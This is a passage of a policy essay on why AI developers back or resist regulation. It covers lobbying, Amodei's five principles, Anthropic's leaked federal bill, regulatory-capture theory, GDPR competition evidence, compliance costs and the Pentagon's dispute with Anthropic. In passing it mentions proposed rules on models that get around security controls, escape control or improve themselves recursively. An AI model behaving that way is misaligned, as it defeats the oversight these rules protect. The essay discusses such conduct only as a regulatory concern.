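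The first change matches the Hugging Face incident almost exactly. OpenAI would presumably have added such monitoring anyway, so the law would add little burden, but it would allow the state to punish OpenAI for letting the monitoring lapse. The Chicago meatpackers also came to accept inspection after a loss of confidence. The changes would bind OpenAI's rivals too, and an expert told Fortune (2026) that preventing harm may be only part of the company's aim.

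On 9 September OpenAI went further and called for mandatory national rules. The Next Web reported that the proposed requirements included written notice whenever a model gets around security controls, and tests of a model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developer intended) before release. Requiring tests before release is much closer to Altman's 2023 position than to his 2025 one, though it matters a great deal whether the company or someone else decides if the model has passed.

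In the same announcement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane endorsed four California bills. One was SB 813, the voluntary audit scheme, so supporting it did not commit OpenAI to anything.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies choose their public statements with an audience in mind. Their spending is less visible, and in OpenAI's case some of the money from people close to the company supports a different policy from the one it has praised in public. Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that while Lehane praised the states, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund super PACs (political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that want a national framework to override state rules. The best known, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Brockman, the venture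 capital firm a16z and others.

Stan thinks the positions are consistent because OpenAI wants to help write the rules, wherever that happens. The pattern fits this explanation, but Brockman donates as an individual, and his views may differ from OpenAI's. Lehane also says openly that he prefers a national law. The tension is mainly over what such a law should contain, and a campaign to remove state rules can succeed without producing any national ones.

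Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta set up its own super PACs in 2025, with tens of millions of dollars, to support candidates friendly to the industry.

Federal lobbying budgets are smaller. These are the totals for April to June 2026 from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026):

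| Company | Lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Google | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | Nearly $2 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. But $2 million is tiny beside its revenue, so the amounts are weak evidence of how much any company cares about legislation. Lobbying disclosures also list the subjects a company raised but not which side it took. Anthropic's included AI safety standards and export controls, but also defence procurement and AI in health care. Some of its lobbying was an emergency response to the government restricting its models, which it had to negotiate over in June.

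### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei's essay of 30 November contains the most demanding proposals that the head of a leading developer has made. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, set them out:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or begin to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
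- Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test every frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block its release, and even its training or internal use.
- Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators roughly the access its employees have.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. For example, a much more capable model might have to wait before it could help build its successor.
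- The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

A company seeking credibility would ask for the tests and the embedded evaluators. The power to block a model would also make the penalty for a broken promise far heavier than any fine. Amodei wants such decisions to follow a "well-defined administrative process", which fits the desire for predictability. He also said that one careless company could put the public at risk even if every other company were safe. If he is sincere about the danger, that is a reason to want a law.

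The limit on the whole industry's pace is harder to interpret because, as Karpf noted, Anthropic is currently winning the race. If Anthropic is six months ahead of a rival and both have to move at half speed, the rival will need a year to reach Anthropic's current position. A uniform slowdown can therefore lengthen a leader's head start, while a waiting period for only the most capable models would shorten it. Whether a limit would benefit Anthropic commercially depends on details that Amodei has not settled.

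Anthropic has begun to follow some of these principles on its own. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research aimed at improving future models, and it postponed training its next model from November to January. The postponement probably costs more than the 14-day wait. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, based on the company's share prospectus, that it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort, so the postponement went somewhat further than he expected.

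### The bill that Anthropic circulated

Six weeks before the essay, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal law that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft's terms were considerably weaker than the November principles.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) described when the leaked bill would allow a model to be blocked. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but the developer could pay them.

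*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July. Both bills would displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act sets standards for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft let evaluators certify themselves and did not let the Commerce Department set standards for them. Under the draft, a court deciding whether to block a model had to consider the harm to the developer and its users, but not the harm of leaving the model on sale. Hashim found some of the draft's provisions better than the FRONTIER Act's, including those on security and on AI that automates AI research.

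A company seeking credibility should have disliked this draft. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI warned that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Gujarat's polluters and Delve's clients bought audits in much the same way. But a company might want the court procedure after the federal government suddenly restricted its models. Hashim traced the draft to that experience.

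Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legal language. In the statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he said the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law, partly because they were too new. He promised to rewrite the pre-emption wording, which was "not precise enough". On 7 December, Amodei said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

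That may well be true, and if so, the essay is a better guide to Amodei's own views. But the draft is better evidence of what Anthropic was willing to accept from Congress. A bill that creates a power to block dangerous models has to specify how many people must be at risk and who has to prove it, while an essay can call for that power without those details.

The frontier pre-emption in both bills would mainly protect developers from stricter state laws in future. It would save them little paperwork now, because the three state laws it would replace are already so similar. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that only a handful of the thousands of state AI bills each session concern catastrophic risk, and most of the others would survive. Pre-emption would make rules more predictable, but it wouldn't help customers if the federal standard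 is weak.

### Does political risk make support more believable?

In its prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic warns investors that its positions on AI regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists possible consequences, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for staff. The company says it expects to keep speaking out anyway.

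*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a further warning that the rules Anthropic supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors". It also quotes a complaint that regulators have used the company's disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than "less transparent competitors". If disclosure brings closer scrutiny, a company that already discloses a lot has a selfish reason to want everyone else to disclose as much.

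A company's position on a law is better evidence of its motives when taking that position costs it money. Suppose a company expects a law to raise its profits by $100 million, but expects its support for the law to cost it $300 million in lost government business. If it supports the law anyway, it must want something besides that profit, though we can't tell what from the cost alone. The company might want to prevent a catastrophe, or it might want customers and recruits who admire it for taking a stand.

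Several facts weaken the inference in Anthropic's case. Prospectuses list almost every conceivable risk. Anthropic's most expensive conflict, with the Defense Department, began when it refused certain military uses of its models, not when it endorsed a safety bill. Nolan reported that Anthropic thinks this conflict could make customers delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. But its record growth among Ramp's customers that month suggests it may have lost little private business as a result.

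Anthropic also couldn't have known how much its positions would cost, so its decision to continue after the events of 2026 is more informative than its earlier endorsements. Shareholders will have little power to reverse that decision. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and that Anthropic has a legal duty to balance profit against the public benefit.

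I think the political pressure Anthropic faced for supporting regulation makes it considerably more believable that the company wants some regulation. The pressure is much weaker evidence of which rules Anthropic wants, because it also gave the company a reason to write a bill that made models hard to block.

### Workday and the hiring bills

Companies other than frontier developers also promote AI rules. Workday sells personnel software to large employers, including tools that help sort job applications. Recorded Future News reported in March 2024 that Workday had promoted AI bills in several states, some of which closely resembled language it had supplied. The bills would have required companies to assess whether automated tools discriminate in decisions such as hiring.

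Workday has a direct interest in customers' trust. An employer can't easily tell whether a screening tool unfairly rejects older applicants, and it may be sued if the tool does. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued Workday itself in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of other applicants nationwide. Workday denies the allegations. Being able to show that it had met a legal standard would reassure cautious employers and might help Workday in court.

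Critics objected that some of the bills covered only tools that were a "controlling" factor in a decision. Workday says that its customers, not its software, decide whom to hire, so it could have gained the reputation of a regulated supplier even though the bills would not have covered many of its tools. The bills also relied mostly on companies to assess themselves, which is more consistent with seeking predictable rules than with seeking credibility. However, Workday later obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which requires an outside check.

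Workday doesn't train frontier models and has never been central to the debate about AI catastrophe. Ordinary commercial motives easily explain its support for regulation, which makes similar support from AI developers less surprising.

### Which motives fit which companies

Anthropic's record best fits the motives of credibility and concern about harm, since it has supported audits, opposed protection from liability and accepted some delay. Its October draft is a serious exception, which looks like an attempt to get predictable treatment from the federal government. OpenAI has wanted uniform rules under almost every strategy it has tried. Its support for audits and its response to the Hugging Face incident also fit the credibility motive, but its support for SB 3444 does not.

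Google and Microsoft also fit the predictability explanation. Both had sold software to businesses for many years before the AI boom, so they have less to gain from an outside check that would reassure those customers about newer suppliers. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and has less reason to seek the confidence of corporate buyers. It refused to sign even the EU's voluntary code. Customers can measure the speed of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia benefits when as many companies as possible build AI. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt.

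The positions of smaller suppliers are harder to classify. An independent check could help a company like Cohere, which sells AI to banks and defence ministries and competes with much better-known companies. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, wrote in September 2026 that AI needs guardrails but that the largest labs' plan for writing them amounted to a cartel. Mistral signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, but that same summer its chief executive joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to postpone much of the AI Act. Both companies seem willing to follow rules, as long as their largest rivals don't design them and the companies have time to prepare.

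This pattern across companies is more informative than any single endorsement. The two developers that back audits most clearly are also the ones that most need businesses to trust a fairly new supplier, as we would expect if they back audits to gain credibility. But AI is nearly their whole business, so they would take more interest in these laws than Google or Meta whatever their motives. Many of their employees also worry about catastrophic risks, which could also explain their support.

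Timing weakens the evidence further. OpenAI welcomed New York's law once the state had agreed to it, and Meta praised SB 53 only after the legislature had passed it. If a bill is going to pass anyway, a company loses nothing by endorsing it and may gain some influence over the details. Opposition can also mislead, because a company may attack a bill it finds acceptable to get better terms.

OpenAI and Anthropic support the Illinois audits but may never have to pay for one. The audits don't begin until 2028, and Congress could displace the Illinois law before then by passing either the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft. A company that wants audits for credibility should then insist that the federal replacement be at least as strict.

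## When does regulation shut out competitors or become captured?

A fire code written in good faith can protect large hotels from competition by requiring sprinklers that put small hotels out of business. Regulatory capture occurs when, for example, a hotel chain persuades an inspector to ignore broken sprinklers in the chain's hotels.

Guests may pay more for a room if the code has closed small hotels, but the sprinklers work. If the chain has won over the inspector, guests see a safety certificate that they shouldn't believe, so capture is the worse problem for a company that wants regulation to make its promises believable. The two problems can also occur together, for example if large hotels lobby for a code that requires the exact type of sprinkler they have already installed.

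### How companies profit from rules

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation, and that governments mostly design it for their benefit. Suppose a rule would give five companies $20 million each and cost 100 million customers $1.50 each. The customers would lose $150 million and the companies would gain only $100 million, but no customer will spend a day fighting over $1.50, while each company would spend $1 million on lobbyists. Politicians therefore hear mostly from the companies, which can also offer donations and jobs.

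Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railways. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. His theory works best when an industry is united, but several AI companies back laws that others oppose.

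A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the market price rises by more than the company's added cost per sale, as Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose a rule costs every AI supplier $1 million a year, which is $100 per contract for a supplier with 10,000 contracts and $10,000 per contract for one with 100. If the small suppliers raise their prices by $10,000 to cover the cost, and customers have nowhere cheaper to go, the large supplier can do the same and gain $9,900 per contract, or $99 million a year.

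The large supplier profits immediately and doesn't need to drive anyone out of business, unlike a company that sells at a loss to ruin its competitors. Customers pay more for the same service, whereas inspections in the earlier hospital example made the service more valuable.

Bruce Yandle, who had worked as an economist for federal regulators, described the politics of regulation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales in many parts of the American South for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Politicians could please both groups while citing only the Baptists' reasons in public.

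A similar alliance formed over air pollution in 1977. Congress in effect required new coal power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air. Mining interests in the eastern states, where much of the coal was high in sulphur, wanted to stop power companies from switching to cleaner western coal. A simple limit on emissions would have let each power station choose whichever was cheaper, scrubbers or low-sulphur coal.

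In AI, people who fear a catastrophe resemble the Baptists, and a developer that expects to gain customers from regulation resembles the bootleggers. One company can easily be both. The bootleggers' support for a law is a good reason to check whether its details serve its stated purpose, but it doesn't make the law bad.

### What Europe's privacy law did to competition

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It restricts how companies collect and share personal data, and its main duties apply to companies of every size, so it is a useful test of whether a well-intentioned rule protects established companies from competitors.

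Most websites rely on outside technology vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used in 2018 for a visitor who appeared to be in France. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so market concentration rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share.

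By the end of 2018, the drop in vendor use and the rise in concentration had disappeared overall, but not in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. Use of advertising vendors was still down 6% after an initial fall of 24%, and concentration in advertising was still up 6% after an initial rise of 25%.

Despite the recovery, the law might have had a lasting effect if regulators had enforced it. They issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have returned to their old habits because there was no penalty for doing so. Websites had also been adding vendors for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group to show how fast that growth would have continued without the law.

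*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) tracked more than 110,000 websites from a year before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect to six months after. Google lost business in advertising and in analytics, which measures how visitors use a site, but proportionally less than its competitors did. Its market share rose by 0.4 percentage points in advertising, from about 27%, and by 1.4 points in analytics, from about 39%. Its share in video and audio players fell by 1.1 points, from about 76%. These changes are small, and the paper does not claim that the GDPR caused them.

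Their explanation for Google's gains is especially relevant to AI. Under the GDPR, a website can share responsibility for a vendor's violations, so it may prefer a large vendor that seems legally safer. A small vendor might be just as careful as Google, but a website can't easily find out. A believable independent check could have reduced Google's advantage. The GDPR allowed for privacy certificates, but the first EU-wide one didn't arrive until 2022.

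The effect on mobile apps looks much larger. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of apps available fell by about a third during 2018, from 2.8 million. The rate of new app releases fell by 47% and did not recover in the five quarters of data after GDPR took effect.

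Some of the missing apps would have been popular. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the study, reports that the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, almost as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues estimated that in the long run app users would lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps. That estimate comes from an economic model and leaves out any benefit from better privacy that users don't notice.

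*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, a critique by other researchers, argues that the study by Janßen and colleagues had no control group and probably overestimated how many app removals the law caused. Google had begun a major purge of low-quality apps in December 2017, and the total number of apps on Apple's store didn't fall in the same way. The decline in new apps is harder to dismiss because it also happened on Apple's store, where Google's purge can't explain it. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

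These findings are more relevant to the EU AI Act, which covers many small companies, than to the American frontier laws. A few hours with a lawyer can wipe out the profit of someone who earns €1,000 a year from an app, but companies that train frontier models have far larger budgets.

### What do AI laws cost?

The few available estimates of the cost of complying with AI rules are rough. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) cites research that put the yearly cost of complying with the EU AI Act at up to $35,000 per company, excluding certification. A company that needs a formal quality management system for a high-risk product could pay far more. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that setting one up from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000. The higher figure is 3.3% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in €10 million, and 0.03% for one that takes in €1 billion.

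*How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, published by AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, compared official cost estimates with those of three chatbots. For a proposed federal rule requiring developers of powerful models to report to the Commerce Department, officials expected the first year's work to take 333 hours, while Claude estimated 1,140, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280. AEI concluded that officials systematically underestimate costs, but ChatGPT's estimate for this rule was lower than the official one, and chatbots' guesses are weak evidence.

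The figures for the three state laws are a rough budget rather than a proper estimate. Suppose a large developer employs five people at $400,000 each to maintain its safety framework, write reports and handle incidents. That costs $2 million a year, and the same team can cover all three laws because they are so similar. Illinois also requires an audit. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's work, so an audit ten times as large would cost about $2.75 million at $10,000 per person per week.

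A smaller frontier developer only has to publish transparency reports and report incidents. If this work takes as many hours as Claude estimated for the federal proposal, it costs $228,000 at $200 an hour. The table shows these costs as a share of yearly revenue. For the largest company, it uses Anthropic's recent revenue pace of $68 billion a year.

| Duties | Yearly cost | Revenue of $20 million | Revenue just over $500 million | Revenue of $68 billion |
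|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, without certification | $35,000 | 0.2% | 0.007% | Less than 0.0001% |
| State reports that every frontier developer must make | $228,000 | 1.1% | 0.05% | 0.0003% |
| All large-developer duties in California and New York | $2 million | Exempt | 0.4% | 0.003% |
| The same duties plus the Illinois audit | $4.75 million | Exempt | 0.95% | 0.007% |

Per dollar of revenue, the $4.75 million cost is more than 100 times as high for the company just over the threshold as for Anthropic, which takes in that much in less than 40 minutes. But even 1% of revenue is unlikely to ruin a company that can afford to train a frontier model. If the true cost were four times as high, it would be almost 4% of revenue, which could matter a good deal to a company with thin profits.

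Delay may cost developers more than paperwork does. If a rule delayed every new model by a month, each developer would lose roughly a month of the sales it expected from that model. This loss grows with the size of the company, so it protects large companies from smaller competitors much less than a fixed cost does, even if it is far more expensive.

### What the $500 million threshold changes

The threshold exempts a developer with $20 million in revenue from the large-developer duties and the audit, which would cost it almost a quarter of that revenue. The rule then puts large companies at a disadvantage, because if they raise their prices to cover the cost of complying, an exempt competitor can raise its prices too and keep the extra revenue.

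Clifford Chance's *SB 53 California Sets Standards for AI Transparency* (2025) explains that California counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates, so a large company can't avoid the duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

California uses the same computing threshold as Illinois, 10²⁶ operations, which excludes most startups. According to *SB 53 FAQs*, an explanation of the California bill on the Effective Altruism Forum, a training run of that size would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. If a company spends $70 million on a training run, spending $228,000 on reports adds about 0.3%. But computing gets cheaper. If the cost halved every year, a $70 million run would cost less than $9 million in three years, and the law would reach much smaller companies unless legislators raised the threshold.

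A revenue threshold can discourage companies from growing past it. Many French labour rules begin at 50 employees, and economists have found an unusually large number of French companies with 49. In the example above, a developer that crosses $500 million takes on about $4.5 million in extra costs. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $22.5 million in revenue to cover them. A frontier developer that doubles its revenue every year would add that much in a little over two weeks, so few are likely to limit their growth to stay below the threshold.

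The revenue threshold, meant to protect small competitors, also leaves a gap in safety because it exempts companies with large investments but few sales. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no sales doesn't need an audit, even if its model is as dangerous as any other.

### How costs reach exempt companies

Customers can require an audit even when the law doesn't. Suppose a bank buys only from AI suppliers that have passed an Illinois-style audit. A startup with $20 million in revenue then has to pay for one or lose the bank's business. Even a reduced audit costing $500,000 would take 2.5% of its revenue. Small meatpackers without the government's stamp were in a similar position after 1891.

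The startup might also struggle to find an auditor. If only a few firms can do the work, they will probably serve the largest developers first, because those developers can pay more and the law requires them to hire an auditor every year.

Large developers can pass on duties as well as costs to the startups that build on their models. A developer that has promised to prevent misuse may require in its contracts that these startups verify their users' identities or keep records, even though no state law requires them to.

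Rules on open models could have a bigger effect. Anyone can download an open model's weights and run the model on their own computers, so startups use open models to avoid paying a large developer for every request. But the company that publishes the weights can't take them back or see what people do with them. If a law made the company responsible for everything others did with its model, it might stop publishing the weights. A startup that spends $50,000 a year running an open model might then have to pay $300,000 for a closed one.

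None of the three state laws bans open models. In Europe, a company that adapts someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on a model developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Most startups use far less. The risk that regulation will shut out competitors by limiting their use of open models therefore lies mainly in future bills.

### How companies influence AI policy

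Capture is more likely in AI, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who recognize that they lack expertise look for experts, but many of those experts work for the companies the rules would cover.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports 17 interviews with policy experts, held in January and February 2024. The experts included congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, but none worked for a general-purpose AI developer at the time. The paper defines capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, a company that persuades legislators to correct a mistake has not captured them.

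In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting, where companies affect which problems and solutions officials consider, as an important channel of influence. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy such as private meetings, ten mentioned influence through academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control over information about their models.

Some interviewees worried that voluntary policies, such as Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, were setting the agenda for regulation. They were right about the direction regulation would take, since all three state laws now require large developers to publish a safety framework. Whether this is capture depends on what legislators would otherwise have done. They might have set a maximum level of risk or passed no law at all.

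A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. The legal scholar Stavros Gadinis has claimed that the EU AI Act copied what companies were already doing. Copying can be sensible, since officials at least know the practices are feasible. The important questions are whether a rule makes the leading companies change anything, and whether the changes it forces on other companies make their products safer.

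Most interviewees worried more about weak or absent rules than about overly strict ones. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it mattered much. One said developers weren't trying to build moats through regulation because they had yet to sell their products successfully, a reason that is now out of date. Another said that regulatory barriers don't matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". This still seems right, because the $4.75 million budget above is less than half a percent of the cost of such a run.

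Most interviewees did not believe that capture had already happened in American AI policy, but they spoke before any of the three state laws existed. Seventeen interviews can also show which kinds of influence experts notice, but not how often each kind works.

In a larger study, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 ways companies can capture regulation, from lobbying and political donations to exaggerating what their products can do, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and 75 were Reuters reports from periods around three international AI summits. The team found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none.

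These numbers depend heavily on the choice of articles and on the readers' judgment. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' collection but in only 3% of the Reuters reports. Two people labeled each article separately. They chose exactly the same labels for 21 articles and had no label in common for 35, before discussing their disagreements and agreeing on a final list.

The list also covers much more than capture in the usual sense. Ignoring existing laws and misinterpreting them are among its most common items, but a company can break copyright law without influencing the regulator. Birhane and colleagues say their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. The list is most useful as a set of things to check when a particular rule changes.

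### Who writes the technical standards?

The EU AI Act leaves many practical details to European standards organizations. For example, the Act might require a hiring system to be accurate, while a standard describes how to test its accuracy. Once the EU formally adopts a standard, officials presume that a company following it complies with the matching part of the law. The people who write the standard therefore have a lot of influence over what the law means in practice.

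Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that experts from technology companies dominate this drafting work and that independent experts and civil society have little say. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it is not neutral, but its concern is plausible. Drafting takes years of meetings. A large company can pay a team to attend them, while academics, campaigners and small companies often struggle to find the time and money.

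Standards committees need what company engineers know, so having many of them on a committee doesn't by itself prove capture. Better evidence would be a committee weakening a draft for no technical reason after company experts objected. A standard could also shut out smaller competitors if it required a kind of documentation that only large companies already kept.

One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that some companies might be deliberately delaying standards. But committees that need broad agreement are often slow, so the late arrival of the European standards isn't evidence of deliberate delay.

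### Capture by blocking rules

Companies can also block a rule that would help the public, for the same reason Stigler gave. If an audit law would cost five companies $20 million each and benefit 100 million people by $1.50 each, each company has far more reason to fight the law than any one person has to support it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls capture that weakens regulation "corrosive".

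The arguments Birhane and colleagues found most often were that regulation stifles innovation (16 of the 100 articles) and that it creates red tape (15). Both are arguments for fewer rules, whereas a company that wanted regulation to keep out competitors would want more. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies also warn officials that regulation could make America lose an AI race with China.

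Yandle's alliance can form against a rule as easily as for one. Some people oppose AI laws because they believe in free software or small government, and investors who would lose money under those laws can leave the public argument to them. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another tactic, in which an industry complains of regulatory capture to stop a regulation.

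Opposing a bill isn't capture by itself. A company may oppose one because it would do more harm than good, and a legislator may agree for the same reason. Calling the result capture requires showing that the public lost something. This is hard for AI because people disagree about how large the risks are. In interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts named 14 goals for AI regulation.

A weak law can be worse for customers than no law. Without a law, a careful hospital knows it has to investigate an AI developer itself. If a law requires an audit but lets the developer choose the most lenient auditor, the hospital may rely on the audit instead of investigating.

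### Is Anthropic pursuing regulatory capture?

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded to a post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark by accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

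The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. A week later, Fortune (2025) reported that Dario Amodei had published a statement against what he called "inaccurate claims". He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue and that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers. The investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm owns part of Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys".

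Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported in August that Sacks had repeated the accusation on his podcast since leaving the post. Another investor on the podcast said he had heard from several people that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". This account is second-hand, and it describes a prediction of enormous success, not a plan to achieve it through regulation.

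Sacks is a venture capitalist and may have an interest in fewer rules, but that doesn't make him wrong. The weakest part of his charge is the claim about startups, because the frontier laws that Anthropic backed exempt small companies from the most expensive duties, and most of the state AI bills have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Amodei's answer about customers is incomplete, because Anthropic could want to help startups that buy Claude while burdening those that compete with it by training their own frontier models.

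Sacks would have a stronger case if internal documents showed that Anthropic expected a law to weaken particular competitors. His case would also be stronger if the company lobbied against exemptions for small developers, or lobbied for expensive requirements that it already meets and that do little for safety. It would count in Anthropic's favour if the company backed rules that cost it more than they cost its competitors, or insisted on evaluators it could not choose.

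The evidence most awkward for Anthropic so far is its leaked draft of a federal bill, which would have let evaluators certify themselves. Sacks described capture through harsh rules for startups. If the draft was an attempt at capture, it was close to the opposite, because it would probably have produced a weak rule for Anthropic.

Better evidence about startups should come after the Illinois audits begin in 2028. If Sacks is right, fewer new companies will train frontier models than computing costs alone would predict, and small suppliers will lose contracts because they have no audit. If newcomers keep arriving and growing past $500 million, regulation probably does little to protect incumbents.

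## What happens to trust when government decides case by case?

A certificate helps a buyer only if officials grant and refuse it for reasons connected with safety. Suppose 100 AI suppliers apply, and ten are unsafe. A competent regulator refuses eight of the unsafe ones, plus two safe ones by mistake. A hospital that picks a certified supplier then has about a 2% chance of getting an unsafe one, compared with 10% if it picks at random from all 100. But if officials let six of those eight through because the companies have friends in government, the chance rises to about 8%, which is only slightly better than picking at random.

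Political refusals also mislead buyers. If the competent regulator refused ten more safe companies for criticizing the government, only eight of the 20 companies it refused would be unsafe, instead of eight of ten.

Political decisions also make supply less reliable. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the government abruptly cuts off the hospital's supplier, at a cost to the hospital of $400,000, or $20,000 a year on average. A standby contract with a second supplier might cost $8,000 a year and reduce the damage to $50,000, which brings the average yearly cost down to $10,500. The hospital would probably sign the standby contract and pay its main supplier $10,500 a year less. The main supplier can't recover that money by being more careful, because the risk doesn't depend on how careful it is.

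Under discretionary oversight, government officials decide case by case, without published criteria that bind them. American AI companies faced a good deal of it in 2026.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

By mid-2025 Anthropic had passed some of the government's strictest checks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Defense Department granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 officials approved Claude at FedRAMP High, the program's top level for unclassified data. A month later the department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

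Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible.

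On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would treat the company as a danger to national security, or force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which would treat it as essential to national security.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about the contract and said "we are very close here".

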